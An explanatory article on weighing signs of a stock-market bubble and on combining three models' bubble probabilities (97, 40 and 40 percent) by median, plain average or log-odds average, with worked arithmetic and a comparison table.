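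Lamont's change of mind depended heavily on how he treated the missing sign, sales of new shares. He considered it close to essential because he expects well-informed companies to sell shares when their stock is overpriced. Someone who gave all four signs equal weight would have been three-quarters of the way to declaring a bubble in February.

The first sign requires judgement too. In June, analysts expected the long-term earnings of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2 percent a year. Since 1985 they had predicted 13 percent on average, and actual growth had been about 7 percent. After five years, earnings would be 2.5 times their starting level at 20.2 percent, but only 1.4 times at 7 percent. Share prices that look reasonable at the higher growth rate could therefore look far too high at the lower one.

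### Combining 97, 40 and 40

Someone who wants one number from the study's three readings has to choose how to combine them. The median, or middle reading, is 40 percent. The plain average is 59 percent. A third method averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

(3.48 − 0.41 − 0.41) / 3 = 0.89

1 / (1 + exp(−0.89)) = 71 percent

The 71 percent estimate is very close to Lamont's 70 percent, but only by coincidence. Lamont was judging the market in November, while the estimate is based entirely on articles up to September.

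The three rules react differently when the set of models changes:

| Readings | Median | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 40, 40 | 40% | 59% | 71% |
| 97, 40 | 68.5% | 68.5% | 82% |
| 97, 97, 40 | 97% | 78% | 90% |
| 99.6, 40, 40 | 40% | 60% | 83% |

The median makes sense if one model may be badly wrong, because it doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is. But it counts each model equally, and the two alternative models may be too similar to count separately. If the researchers had instead included two versions of the dynamic factor model and one alternative, the median would have been 97 percent.

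The plain average is correct if exactly one of the models is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. More generally, if w is the chance that the dynamic factor model is right and the alternatives would otherwise be right,

P(bubble) = w × 0.97 + (1 − w) × 0.40

With w at one third, the formula gives 59 percent. The test on past bubbles gives some reason to trust the dynamic factor model less, and lowering w to 10 percent gives 46 percent. This rule seems the most useful here because the models disagree about how to read the same articles, and to use it the reader has to state how much to trust each model.

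Averaging log-odds works better when forecasters have different information and their confident predictions have usually been right. It gives extreme readings a lot of influence. Raising the highest reading from 97 to 99.6 percent, which a slightly steeper curve could do, adds less than one point to the plain average but 12 points to the log-odds average. If one model gave exactly 100 percent, the log-odds average would also be 100 percent, however low the other two readings were. Log-odds averaging is hard to justify for this study because the three readings are based on the same scores and the model that gave 97 percent has a doubtful record.

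Researchers who publish a combined figure should choose the rule for combining the models before they see the results, and publish each model's estimate alongside the combined figure. Readers also need to know each model's historical average and how many times it has given an equally high estimate when there was no bubble. A fair summary for September would be "One model put the chance of a bubble at 97 percent and two put it at about 40 percent, for a plain average of 59 percent."

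The researchers should also show how their estimate changes when they vary one setting at a time, as Greenwood and colleagues did by publishing crash rates for five sizes of price run-up.
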